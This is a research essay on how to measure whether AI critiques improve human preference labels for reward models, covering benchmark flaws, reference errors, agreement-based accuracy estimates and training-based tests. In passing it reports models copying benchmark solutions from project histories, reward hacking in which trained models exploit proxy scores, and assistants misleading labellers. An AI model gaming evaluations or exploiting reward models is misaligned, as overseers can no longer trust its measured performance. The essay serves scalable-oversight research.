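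Another drawback of public problems is that an AI model may have seen the solutions during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of particular solutions in SWE-bench Verified. A critic that has memorised the official solution can point labellers to the right answer without finding the bug. It would seem more helpful in the experiment than it would be on new problems, so the experimenter should use problems published after the critic was trained.

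Models may also find existing solutions while they work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A copied solution may well be correct, but it is a person's work, so labellers comparing it with a model's failed attempt could again choose by style.

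### Mathematical answers and formal proofs

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number, and software marks the answer right or wrong. The software can reliably compare the model's answer with the correct one, but mathematicians had to work out the correct answer first.

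Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the institute corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, after finding errors in 42% of the set. Some of these errors may not have made the stored answer wrong, but expert checking had evidently not been enough to make the set reliable.

Checking only the final answer also ignores how the model reached it. The check treats two solutions that end in the same correct number as equal, even if one contains a serious mistake that happened not to affect the result.

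A formal proof avoids both problems. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. Nobody has to know the answer beforehand. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) applies this to 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each problem is stated in Lean, and an AI system has to prove or disprove the statement.

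The checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended question. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2" from the formal version, the number 2 disproves it. Lean would correctly accept that disproof, but it doesn't settle Goldbach's conjecture.

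Other mistakes are harder to spot. Subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0 in Lean, so a formula copied from a textbook may have a different meaning in Lean than it had on paper.

Someone who understands the original question therefore has to read the formal statement, which is usually much less work than checking a long proof. AI help might make this easier, for example by pointing out that the statement covers a case nobody intended. To measure whether such help works, an experimenter would need to have experts decide which formal statements are faithful, or plant errors in the statements.

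Formal checking also gives little information about how flawed a failed proof is, because the checker rejects both a proof that needs a small correction and one that is hopeless. Most mathematical answers from chatbots are in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into Lean before it can check them. The translator can fix a mistake or add a new one, and then the verdict no longer applies to the answer that the labeller read.

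### What passing the tests leaves out

Users may reject a solution that passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

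The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this as a baseline, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which ordinary tests don't measure. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the issue, and better tests might have caught those. The share is uncertain, partly because a sample of 47 is compatible with a baseline from about 54% to 80%. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it.

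METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which concentrated on problems that o3 struggled with. A sample of 27 problems is also too small to rule out a true rate of nearly 19%.

Security flaws are particularly easy for tests to miss. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a user asks for a function that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir". It would open a file in that folder and refuse one in "/private", so it would pass a simple test. But it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir-old". CriticGPT's critique identified this weakness, though it overstated the severity of other issues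 in the same code. If an experimenter's tests did not include a folder with a similar name, a labeller who correctly rejected this solution because of the critique could be marked wrong.

Tests are also a poor guide to whether an answer suits the person who asked. A beginner who wants to learn from a program may need simple code and an explanation, even if a shorter program would run faster. Findeis and colleagues similarly argue that a judge who considers only whether code works may overlook readability, which can make one correct answer better than another.

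The question put to labellers should therefore match what the tests measure. OpenAI asked contractors which solution was correct, which tests can reasonably decide for competition problems. If it had asked which solution they preferred, a contractor might sensibly have chosen a clear program that failed in one rare case over an unreadable one that passed. An experimenter who also wants to measure readability, security or usefulness can use tests to remove solutions that don't work, then ask blinded expert reviewers to choose between the rest.

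## How errors in the reference distort the measured benefit

Every kind of reference contains mistakes. In *Tampered ML*, specialists failed to confirm about a fifth of the planted flaws they checked, and OpenAI found broken tests when it audited problems that engineers had already approved. Such mistakes can hide a benefit from AI help or create a false one, depending on whether assisted labellers tend to make the same mistakes that are in the reference.

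### When the reference makes mistakes of its own

Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and the reference picks it with probability *r*. With only two answers, a label matches the reference if both are right or both are wrong. If a labeller's true accuracy is *a*, whether or not the reference is right, the measured accuracy is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) = (1 − *r*) + (2*r* − 1)*a*.

The term (1 − *r*) is the same for assisted and unassisted labellers, so it cancels when we subtract one group's accuracy from the other's:

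measured gain = (2*r* − 1) × true gain.

A true gain of 10 points is measured as 8 points if the reference is right 90% of the time, and as 6 points if it is right 80% of the time.

In the earlier example of 200 pairs, critiques corrected 30 labels and spoiled 10. A reference with 10% independent errors (*r* = 0.9) would, on average, count 3 of the corrected labels as spoiled and 1 of the spoiled labels as corrected. The experimenter would then measure 28 corrected and 12 spoiled, a gain of eight points instead of ten. The standard error stays at about 3.1 points because the critiques still changed 40 labels. To distinguish the gain from chance as clearly as with a perfect reference, the experiment would need about 1/(2*r* − 1)² times as many pairs, or 1.6 times as many at *r* = 0.9 and 2.8 times at *r* = 0.8.

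Disagreement between experts gives a rough estimate of *r*. If two equally accurate experts make independent mistakes, they disagree on a share *d* = 2*r*(1 − *r*) of pairs, and 2*r* − 1 equals √(1 − 2*d*). *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement between experts of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in the interpretation of satellite images. At those rates, using one expert as the reference would shrink the measured gain to 71% or 63% of its true size. Experts who share mistakes disagree less often, so the formula would overestimate their accuracy.

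An experimenter who knows *r* can divide the measured gain by (2*r* − 1) to recover the true gain. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general correction for graders who mark answers right or wrong one at a time. If they accept a share *s* of right answers and a share α of wrong ones, the measured gain is (*s* − α) times the true gain. For example, if graders accept 98% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a 10-point gain would be measured as 6.8 points. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two similar corrections for medical diagnostic tests, both of which require the reference's error rates.

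Errors in the reference distort ratios more than differences. Suppose help halves labellers' errors, from 10% to 5%. With *r* = 0.9, the measured errors fall from 18% to 14%, a reduction of only 22%. The odds ratio (the odds of a right answer with help divided by the odds without it) drops from 2.11 to 1.35. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found a similar pattern in simulations. An imperfect reference distorted odds ratios substantially even when its errors were independent, while differences between two tests were often fairly reliable.

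### When the assistant and the reference share mistakes

Independence fails if the assistant is wrong on the same pairs as the reference and labellers follow it. Let *R* be the change in labellers' accuracy on pairs where the reference is right, and *W* the change on pairs where it is wrong. The true gain is

*rR* + (1 − *r*)*W*.

Where the reference is wrong, every label that help spoils becomes a match, so the measured gain is

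*rR* − (1 − *r*)*W*.

Suppose the reference is right on 900 of 1,000 pairs and wrong on the other 100. Assistance raises labellers' accuracy by 2 points on the 900, adding 18 right labels, and lowers it by 30 points on the 100, losing 30, so their overall accuracy falls by 1.2 points. But the 30 labels that became wrong now match the reference, so the experimenter counts 48 additional right labels and reports a gain of 4.8 points. Dividing by (2*r* − 1) to correct for an imperfect reference would increase the error by raising the reported gain to 6 points.

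Subtracting one formula from the other gives a more useful correction:

true gain = measured gain + 2(1 − *r*)*W*.

An experimenter who can't measure *W* can still calculate how negative it would have to be to change the conclusion. With *r* = 0.9, a measured gain of 4.8 points is really a loss only if assistance lowers accuracy by more than 24 points on the pairs the reference gets wrong. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 16 points less accurate than unassisted raters where the AI was wrong. If an assistant lowered labellers' accuracy that much on every pair the reference gets wrong, the true effect would be a gain of 1.6 points with *r* = 0.9 and a loss of 1.6 points with *r* = 0.8.

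*W* can also be positive, for example when a critic points out a bug that the experts overlooked. If help raises accuracy by 15 points on the pairs that a 90% accurate reference gets wrong, the true gain is 3 points larger than the measured gain.

Both formulas depend on how help changes labellers' accuracy, not on how accurate they are without it. Experts and labellers may both get hard pairs wrong, so that labellers do badly where the reference is wrong, with or without help. This alone doesn't inflate the measured gain. If *R* and *W* are equal, the measured gain is still (2*r* − 1) times the true gain. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a related result for image classifiers and other models, in which the distortion depends on the covariance between a model's correctness and the error rate of the labels. If this covariance is the same with and without help, it cancels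 when we compare the two.

In the diagnostic-test simulations, too, the difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Assisted and unassisted labellers differ in this way whenever the assistant and the reference share a source of error.

A moderate correlation between a test's errors and the reference's errors can inflate the test's measured accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test that detects 80% of infections is scored against a reference test that detects half of them and has no false positives. If the two tests miss infections independently, the first test's measured detection rate is 80%, which is correct. If their results among infected people have a correlation of 0.4, the measured rate is 96%.

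Experts who see the assistant's suggestions can create this kind of correlation. Schroeder and colleagues had shown it with crowdworkers and left open whether specialists would be harder to sway. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators matched a language model's labels 43.9% of the time on average when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. The model also scored significantly better against the labels made with its suggestions. Ordinary attention checks may not reveal the problem. Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers failed 11.6% of simple comprehension questions, and AI suggestions made no significant difference to that rate.

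### The same decisions scored against two references

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested how much the choice of reference matters. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student judged the images twice, 28 days apart, once alone and once with an AI classifier, in random order. In the AI session, students recorded a diagnosis before they saw the classifier's and could then change it.

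The images came from a public repository that grades each knee from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe osteoarthritis). The researchers counted grade 0 as negative and grades 2 to 4 as positive, and left out grade 1 because it is ambiguous. They had trained the classifier on other images from the repository, using the repository's labels. For the experiment, they picked 50 images so that the classifier agreed with the repository on 35 of them, because students can't show over-reliance on an assistant that is nearly always right.

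A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same images without seeing the repository's labels or the classifier's predictions, and discussed the ones they disagreed about. They graded 23 of the 50 images as ambiguous. They agreed with the repository on 22 of the other 27 and changed five from negative to positive.

Help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the repository's labels, and from 78.4% to 80.8% on the 27 clear images when measured against the panel.

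| Images scored | Reference | Odds ratio | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Repository | 1.23 | Yes |
| 27 clear images | Panel | 1.16 | No |
| 27 clear images | Repository | 1.14 | No |
| 23 ambiguous images | Repository | 1.37 | Yes |
| All 50, ambiguous ones counted as negative | Panel | 1.02 | No |
| All 50, ambiguous ones counted as positive | Panel | 1.11 | No |

The evidence that the panel exposed a false benefit is limited. The odds ratios of 1.23 and 1.16 are close, and an effect of the same size can lose significance just because fewer images remain. On the 27 clear images, the repository's labels gave nearly the same result as the panel's, so most of the change came from dropping the ambiguous images rather than correcting labels.

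The class balance of the remaining images also affects the comparison. The panel considered 21 of the 27 positive, so a student who always answered "osteoarthritis" would have scored 77.8%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images, avoids this problem. It rose by 4.6 points when measured against the panel's labels, almost as much as the 4.9 points against the repository's, but the panel figure relies on only six negative images.

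The panel wasn't clearly the better reference either. Its members' independent judgements had a kappa of only 0.38, even on whether an image was positive or negative. Their grades were also higher on average than those in the repository, so they may just have had a lower threshold for seeing disease.

The ambiguous images provide the strongest evidence that the reference mattered. The researchers compared each student's diagnoses before and after seeing the classifier's, scored against the repository's labels. Seeing the prediction improved accuracy by 7.7 points on the 23 ambiguous images and by 2.5 points on the others. More than half of the apparent benefit came from images that the panel couldn't classify, and the benefit was no longer significant when the researchers counted all of those images as negative or all as positive.

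Baltay and colleagues found no support for the obvious explanation, that the classifier had learned the repository's mistakes. The classifier agreed with the repository on 61% of the 28 images where the panel had departed from the repository's label, and on 82% of the other 22. If it had copied the repository's mistakes, we would expect it to agree with them more often than that. The test is weak, because the researchers had fixed the classifier's mix of errors when they selected the images. The study is therefore good evidence that conclusions can depend on the reference, but it doesn't demonstrate the shared-error formula.

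### Pairs with no single right answer

For some preference pairs, no amount of expertise would settle which answer is better. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguous tasks, which leave out necessary context, from vague ones, which use a poorly defined concept. An experimenter can often fix both. A short explanation of vaccines may suit a child but not a medical student, so telling labellers who asked the question may settle which answer is better. Defining "more helpful" as "more likely to solve the user's problem" may settle other cases. Neither fix settles matters of taste, such as which of two poems is more moving.

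Excluding these pairs is the simplest solution, but the result then applies only to the pairs that remain. This can be a serious limitation, since Baltay and colleagues lost nearly half of their images. Labellers will also still judge such pairs in practice, and the reward model will learn from those labels.

Forcing the experts to choose an answer in every pair keeps all the pairs, but it can reward labellers for sharing the experts' habits. Suppose 60 of 200 pairs have no better answer, and the experts usually pick the longer one. Unassisted labellers match them on 30 of the 60. With an assistant that also favours longer answers, they match on 48. The experimenter counts 18 more correct labels, a gain of 9 percentage points over the 200 pairs, although the labellers have not become more accurate. An assistant that favours shorter answers could produce an equally meaningless loss.

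Forcing ambiguous cases to be labeled positive or negative can also determine what kind of over-reliance an experiment finds. Baltay and colleagues scored the same student decisions both ways. When they counted the ambiguous X-rays as negative, there were 354 cases of over-reliance, and in 247 of them a student had accepted a false alarm. When they counted those X-rays as positive, there were 533 cases, and in all of them a student had accepted a missed diagnosis.

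A third option is to let experts give more than one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tests this for human ratings that developers use to choose an AI judge. It compares forced choices with "response sets", in which raters select every rating they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the standard method using forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

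Forced choices lose information that the experimenter can't recover later. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may firmly disagree, or they may all consider both answers reasonable and pick one at random. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows why this matters using toxicity ratings of online comments. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer. The best judge depended on how many people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic", which the forced ratings could not show. If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at deciding which comments to block. If 30% would have, Mistral Small was the best. It made the same decision as people on 84% of comments, compared with 55% for Claude.

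For preference pairs, a simple remedy is to add the option "either choice is reasonable". In the researchers' simulations, adding this option made one rating per item as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. The study concerned AI judges, so we can't tell from its figures how much forced choices distort the measured benefit of helping people.

When opinions genuinely differ, the experimenter can keep the whole spread of judgements and measure how assistance changes it. Suppose 70% of experts prefer the first of two poems, as do 65% of unassisted labellers and 95% of assisted labellers. If the expert majority counts as the right answer, assistance raises accuracy by 30 percentage points. But it also moves the labellers' split from 5 points away from the experts' split to 25 points away. A reward model trained on the assisted labels would learn this exaggerated preference.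 Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.85, and a 95% preference to 2.94.

Keeping the spread of expert opinion would be a mistake if the minority had overlooked something. If 30% of experts prefer a program because they missed its bug, a labeller who disagrees with them has done better. Experts should therefore check any alleged flaws before the experimenter treats their disagreement as a difference of taste. A sensible compromise is to report accuracy on pairs with a right answer and, separately, how help shifts opinions on the rest.

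### Checking whether a result depends on the reference

The most important precaution is to keep the sources of the assistant and the reference separate. Developers should not train the assistant on labels from the people or dataset that supply the reference, and the people who make the reference should not see the assistant's output. If an AI model has to supply the reference, one from the same company or family as the assistant is a poor choice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own company or family. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

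A model from another company may not be independent either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 preference pairs from RewardBench. The models were right on about 92% of pairs according to the benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have with independent errors.

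However, mistakes in the benchmark could produce the same pattern, because every model that judged a wrongly labelled pair correctly would be marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, and each model makes independent mistakes on 3.3% of pairs. Each would then appear to be right on 92% of pairs, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues showed that random label errors barely affect the correlation among ten weaker judges (five models, each prompted in two ways), but those judges make so many mistakes that a few bad labels matter much less. Experts could settle the question by rechecking the few dozen pairs on which the three leading models contradicted the benchmark.

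A separate reference still has to be accurate and measure the right thing. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth, treats these as distinct requirements. A three-dimensional scan is independent of the ordinary X-ray that the AI reads, but it still misses about a tenth of the cases that tissue samples reveal. Experts' markings on the X-ray are a suitable reference for visible signs of disease, but not for the disease itself. Similarly, hidden tests may be a good reference for whether a program works but a poor one for which of two programs a user would prefer.

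Scoring the same labels against a second, independently made reference shows how much the result depends on the first. Suppose two references agree on 900 of 1,000 pairs, and help appears to add 60 correct labels under the first and 20 under the second. On the 100 disputed pairs, a label that matches one reference contradicts the other, so any gain under the first is an equal loss under the second. Help therefore added a net 40 matching labels on the agreed pairs and moved a net 20 labels towards the first reference on the disputed ones. Experts can re-examine the 100 disputed pairs to find out whether that movement was an improvement. They should also check a random sample of the other 900, because both references may contain the same mistake.

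The experimenter should choose the main reference before collecting any labels, so that the results can't influence the choice. The experimenter should report the gain under both references, along with the numbers of corrected labels, spoiled labels, and pairs that each reference leaves undecided.

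## What can be measured when no answer is known

Developers most want AI help with tasks on which no expert, answer key or program can settle which answer is better. Unlike matters of taste, these tasks may have a right answer that nobody knows yet, such as which of two research plans will succeed. Experimenters therefore need indirect evidence that AI help improves the labels. They can study how often judges agree, ask experts which answers they can rule out, compare models trained on the labels, or extrapolate from results on tasks they can check.

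### Working out accuracy from agreement

Agreement between two labellers only sets an upper limit on their accuracy, but agreement among three can show how accurate each one is if their mistakes are independent and each labeller is equally likely to err whichever answer is right.

For a judge with accuracy *a*, let *x* = 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

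*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) = (1 + *x*₁*x*₂)/2.

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ann and Carol on 66%, and Ben and Carol on 62%. The products of their *x* values are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve Ann, and dividing by the one that doesn't, leaves the square of Ann's *x*:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

Ann's *x* is therefore 0.8, which makes Ben's 0.6 and Carol's 0.4. Their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, calculated without knowing the right answer to any pair. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) gives efficient methods for doing this with larger groups of classifiers and proves that the estimates approach the true accuracies as the data grow, if the classifiers' errors are independent.

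The same agreement rates would also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so the experimenter has to assume the judges do better than chance. That assumption is usually safe, but not for pairs in which the worse answer looks better to almost everyone.

The assumption that errors are symmetric is easy to satisfy for preference labels, because the experimenter can show each labeller the two answers in a fresh random order. Symmetry is less plausible when labellers judge single answers, since they may miss most flaws but rarely reject a sound answer. The agreement rate then depends on both error rates and on the share of answers that are flawed. According to *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023), agreement rates alone can't separate these three quantities.

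AI help breaks the assumption that labellers judge independently. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) gives advisers who did not communicate with each other as an example of nearly independent judges, but labellers who read the same critique have all received the same advice.

Suppose labellers working alone and their assistant are each right 70% of the time. Each labeller adopts the assistant's view on a random 60% of pairs and judges the rest alone. The labellers are still right 70% of the time, but any two of them now agree on 73.1% of pairs instead of 58%, which the formula converts into an estimated accuracy of 84%. The experimenter would report an uplift of 14 points even though accuracy had not changed.

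Adding a fourth judge makes it partly possible to check whether judges share mistakes. Four judges have six agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies, so if two of them share mistakes, usually no set of accuracies will fit all six rates. The check fails if all four rely on the assistant to the same degree, because every agreement rate is then 73.1%, the same as for four independent judges who are each 84% accurate.

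Even unassisted judges aren't fully independent, because some pairs are hard for everyone. If labellers are right 95% of the time on half of the pairs and 55% on the other half, their true accuracy is 75%, but estimating it from their agreement as if they were independent gives 82%.

A safer design would put only one assisted labeller in each group of three, and choose two other judges who have as little in common as possible with the assistant and with each other. One of these two might read the answers unaided, while the other repeats part of the work that the answers describe. The experimenter would still have to assume that the judges are independent, because checking whether they make the same mistakes requires knowing which labels are wrong.

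*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives an upper bound on judges' average accuracy instead of an exact figure, which allows it to use a weaker assumption. The bound holds as long as one judge being right never makes another less likely to be right, so judges can share mistakes. For a large panel whose members agree with each other on a share *g* of items, the bound is about √*g*. If they agree on 60% of items, their average accuracy is at most about 77%, slightly below the 80% limit that follows from the agreement rate without this assumption. But the bound rises with agreement, so it is almost useless for judging the accuracy of labellers whom an assistant has led to agree.

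### Experts who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this kind of partial knowledge to estimate how accurately an AI system answers multiple-choice questions that no single expert could answer.

Each of the *K* options falls in a different specialist's field. For each question, the experimenter picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the option in that specialist's field is right. A "yes" identifies the right answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong option. Because the specialist is picked at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

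A system that chooses the right answer always avoids the excluded option. A system that chooses a wrong answer hits the excluded option one time in *K* − 1. If the system avoids the excluded option on a share *q* of questions, its accuracy is therefore

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, a system that avoids the excluded option on 90% of questions has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. It chose the excluded option on the other 10%, so it was probably wrong on three times as many questions, or 30%.

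An exclusion carries less information than a full answer. Matching the precision of one known answer takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* exclusions on average. That is about four for this system, but 71 for a system that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on sets of questions with known answers, using small OpenAI models. The middle column below uses only exclusions, with enough of them to match the precision of 300 known answers (120 for GPQA). The last column combines exclusions with that smaller set of known answers, giving more weight to the more precise estimate.

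| Questions | Accuracy using every known answer | Exclusions only | Exclusions and some known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro: academic and professional subjects | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| MedQA: medical licensing exams | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| GPQA: graduate-level science | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| MATH: competition mathematics | 44.2% | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

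The combined estimate was within a point of the full figure except on GPQA, which is a small set. Exclusions did much worse when Yin and colleagues asked a model to sort 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Accuracy estimates from exclusions averaged 10.8%, compared with 19.4% measured against known answers, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was about 16 points.

The researchers also used exclusions to guide software that designs AI workflows automatically. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on three sets of questions, so exclusions, though a weak signal, were good enough to guide the search for workflows.

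The researchers generated the exclusions in these tests from the known answers, not from specialists' judgments, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show whether experts are reliable. Expert mistakes would distort the estimates considerably because the formula multiplies them. If 5% of exclusions struck out the right answer, the estimate for the system with 70% accuracy would fall to 61%.

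An ordinary preference label has only two options, so the formula reduces to *A* = *q*. An expert who can rule out one answer has already chosen the other, so the method adds nothing. The method might help if labellers had to choose the best of several answers and specialists each checked for flaws in their own field. But the exclusions would no longer be random, because specialists would exclude only answers whose flaws they could see. If AI help steered labellers away from only those flaws, they would avoid every excluded answer, and the formula would give an accuracy of 100% no matter how often they chose answers with subtler flaws.

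The method also requires that the specialists collectively know the answer. If the experimenter asked all *K* of them about a question, exactly one would say yes, and that would identify the answer. Partitioned supervision therefore suits questions whose answers are spread across several people's expertise. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply where the boundary of the truth is unclear, and that many open-ended problems are hard to turn into a list of options.

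### Training a model on each set of labels

Since the labels are meant to train a better model, an experimenter could compare the models trained on them instead of the labels themselves. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation of critiques but consider it too expensive. It would mean training one model on labels that people made with critiques and another on labels they made without, then comparing the code the two models write.

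Comparing trained models can reveal harm that doesn't show up in label accuracy. If unassisted labellers choose the wrong answer at random on 20% of pairs, their mistakes partly cancel out, and with enough labels the reward model can still learn to rank answers correctly.

Now suppose assisted labellers are right on 90% of pairs but choose the worse answer whenever it cites an invented source, which accounts for the other 10%. Their labels are more accurate overall, but they train the reward model to give invented sources a high score. A model trained against those scores could then put an invented source in nearly every answer, even though only a tenth of the labels were wrong.

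Researchers can study this cheaply by replacing people with a large "gold" model whose preferences count as correct by definition. They train smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then train another model to maximize the smaller models' scores. The gold model can then rate any number of that model's answers. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used this setup to study how a smaller model's scores can keep rising after the gold model's ratings have started to fall.

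*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the approach to creative writing. Its gold model was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled more stories to train two kinds of smaller judge. "Answer-only" judges stated a choice, while "thinking" judges reasoned in writing first. Thinking judges matched the gold model's choices more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, the gold model gave its highest ratings to stories from the model trained with an answer-only judge, and the difference was statistically significant in five of those seven.

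An earlier version of one thinking judge, which matched the gold model on 79.2% of pairs, also trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge that matched it on 82.3%. So an assistant that makes labels more accurate on a fixed set of pairs may not produce a better model, because the final model will write answers unlike any in that set.

These results depend heavily on the gold model, which was itself an answer-only judge from the same family as the smaller ones and may have shared their preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model from that family compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only judges' writers in 42, too close to half to confirm the advantage. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the experiment can't show that reasoning was the cause. High ratings did not rule out obvious faults either. In one setting,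 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's writer opened with the same line when its ratings peaked.

An experimenter could test assisted labelling with a gold model, which would provide the ground truth that real tasks lack. The experimenter would add biases to simulated labels, such as a tendency to believe confident critiques, and measure how much bias it takes to spoil the final model. But the experimenter has to decide which biases to add, and only an experiment with people can show which ones they pick up from a real assistant.

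### Trials with real labels, and who judges them

Several recent trials compare models trained on different labels, although none runs the test McAleese and colleagues describe. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) comes close in one respect, because it tests how a change in the way people label affects the system trained on their labels. The researchers taught some people a rule for choosing between two pieces of behaviour, then compared what an AI system learned from their choices with what it learned from the choices of people who had no such lesson. When the rule was to prefer the behaviour with the smaller regret, meaning the one that fell less far short of the best possible, the system learned near-optimal behaviour more often than it did from the untaught group's choices. A different rule, based on the total reward collected, gave comparatively poor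 results.

In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI model labelled the data and people labelled a targeted 6% or 7% of it. A reward model refined with those human labels then relabelled the whole set. Language models trained on the result won more comparisons against a starting model than those trained only on human labels or only on AI labels. This is good evidence for dividing the work between people and AI, but it doesn't show whether a person who sees a critique makes a better choice.

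*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports better final models after people and AI curated the preference labels together. But it compared them with earlier reward models rather than with the same reward model trained on unassisted labels, so other differences could explain the improvement.

The most carefully controlled trial, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025), used medical calculations instead of preferences. It examined a public set of patient notes from which a model must calculate a risk score. The original answers relied on data that GPT-4 extracted from the notes. The researchers recalculated the answers with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and generally kept those on which at least four of five runs agreed. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves. Their answers matched the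 recalculated ones in 37 cases and the original ones in 10.

Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on the same 4,593 cases, changing only the answers. Both copies started at 28% accuracy on the physicians' 50 cases. The one trained on recalculated answers reached 51.9% and the other 38.4%. The gap would be smaller on typical cases, because the researchers picked these 50 for the size of the disagreement. On three related medical tests, the advantage was only about one point. The reported 95% interval for the main result, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is suspiciously narrow for 50 cases and appears to reflect variation between stages of training more than the choice of cases.

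This trial worked because physicians could calculate the scores themselves. When nobody knows the right answer, someone still has to judge which of the two final models is better, and the result may depend on the judge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared an assistant trained on labels that a version of Claude had produced without human supervision with one trained on the human labels used for commercial models. Another reward model rated the two equally on average, but if it shared a bias with either set of labels, it would have favoured the assistant trained on those labels.

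In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), non-expert people and AI judges compared the same kind of final answers without knowing which model wrote them, and both groups favoured the newly trained model over the starting model. The majority verdict of four AI judges favoured the new model in 63.3% of comparisons and the starting model in 13.3%. The people's majority verdict favoured the new model in 50.7% and the starting model in 8.7%, with many more ties.

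Judges comparing a model trained on assisted labels with one trained on unassisted labels might not agree on which is better. The first model has learned to write what assisted labellers approve of, so assisted judges would tend to prefer it even if the assistant had misled the labellers. Unassisted judges would have the opposite bias, because the other model has learned to satisfy people like them. The experimenter needs judges who share neither group's mistakes, but finding them raises the original problem of establishing whose judgments are accurate.

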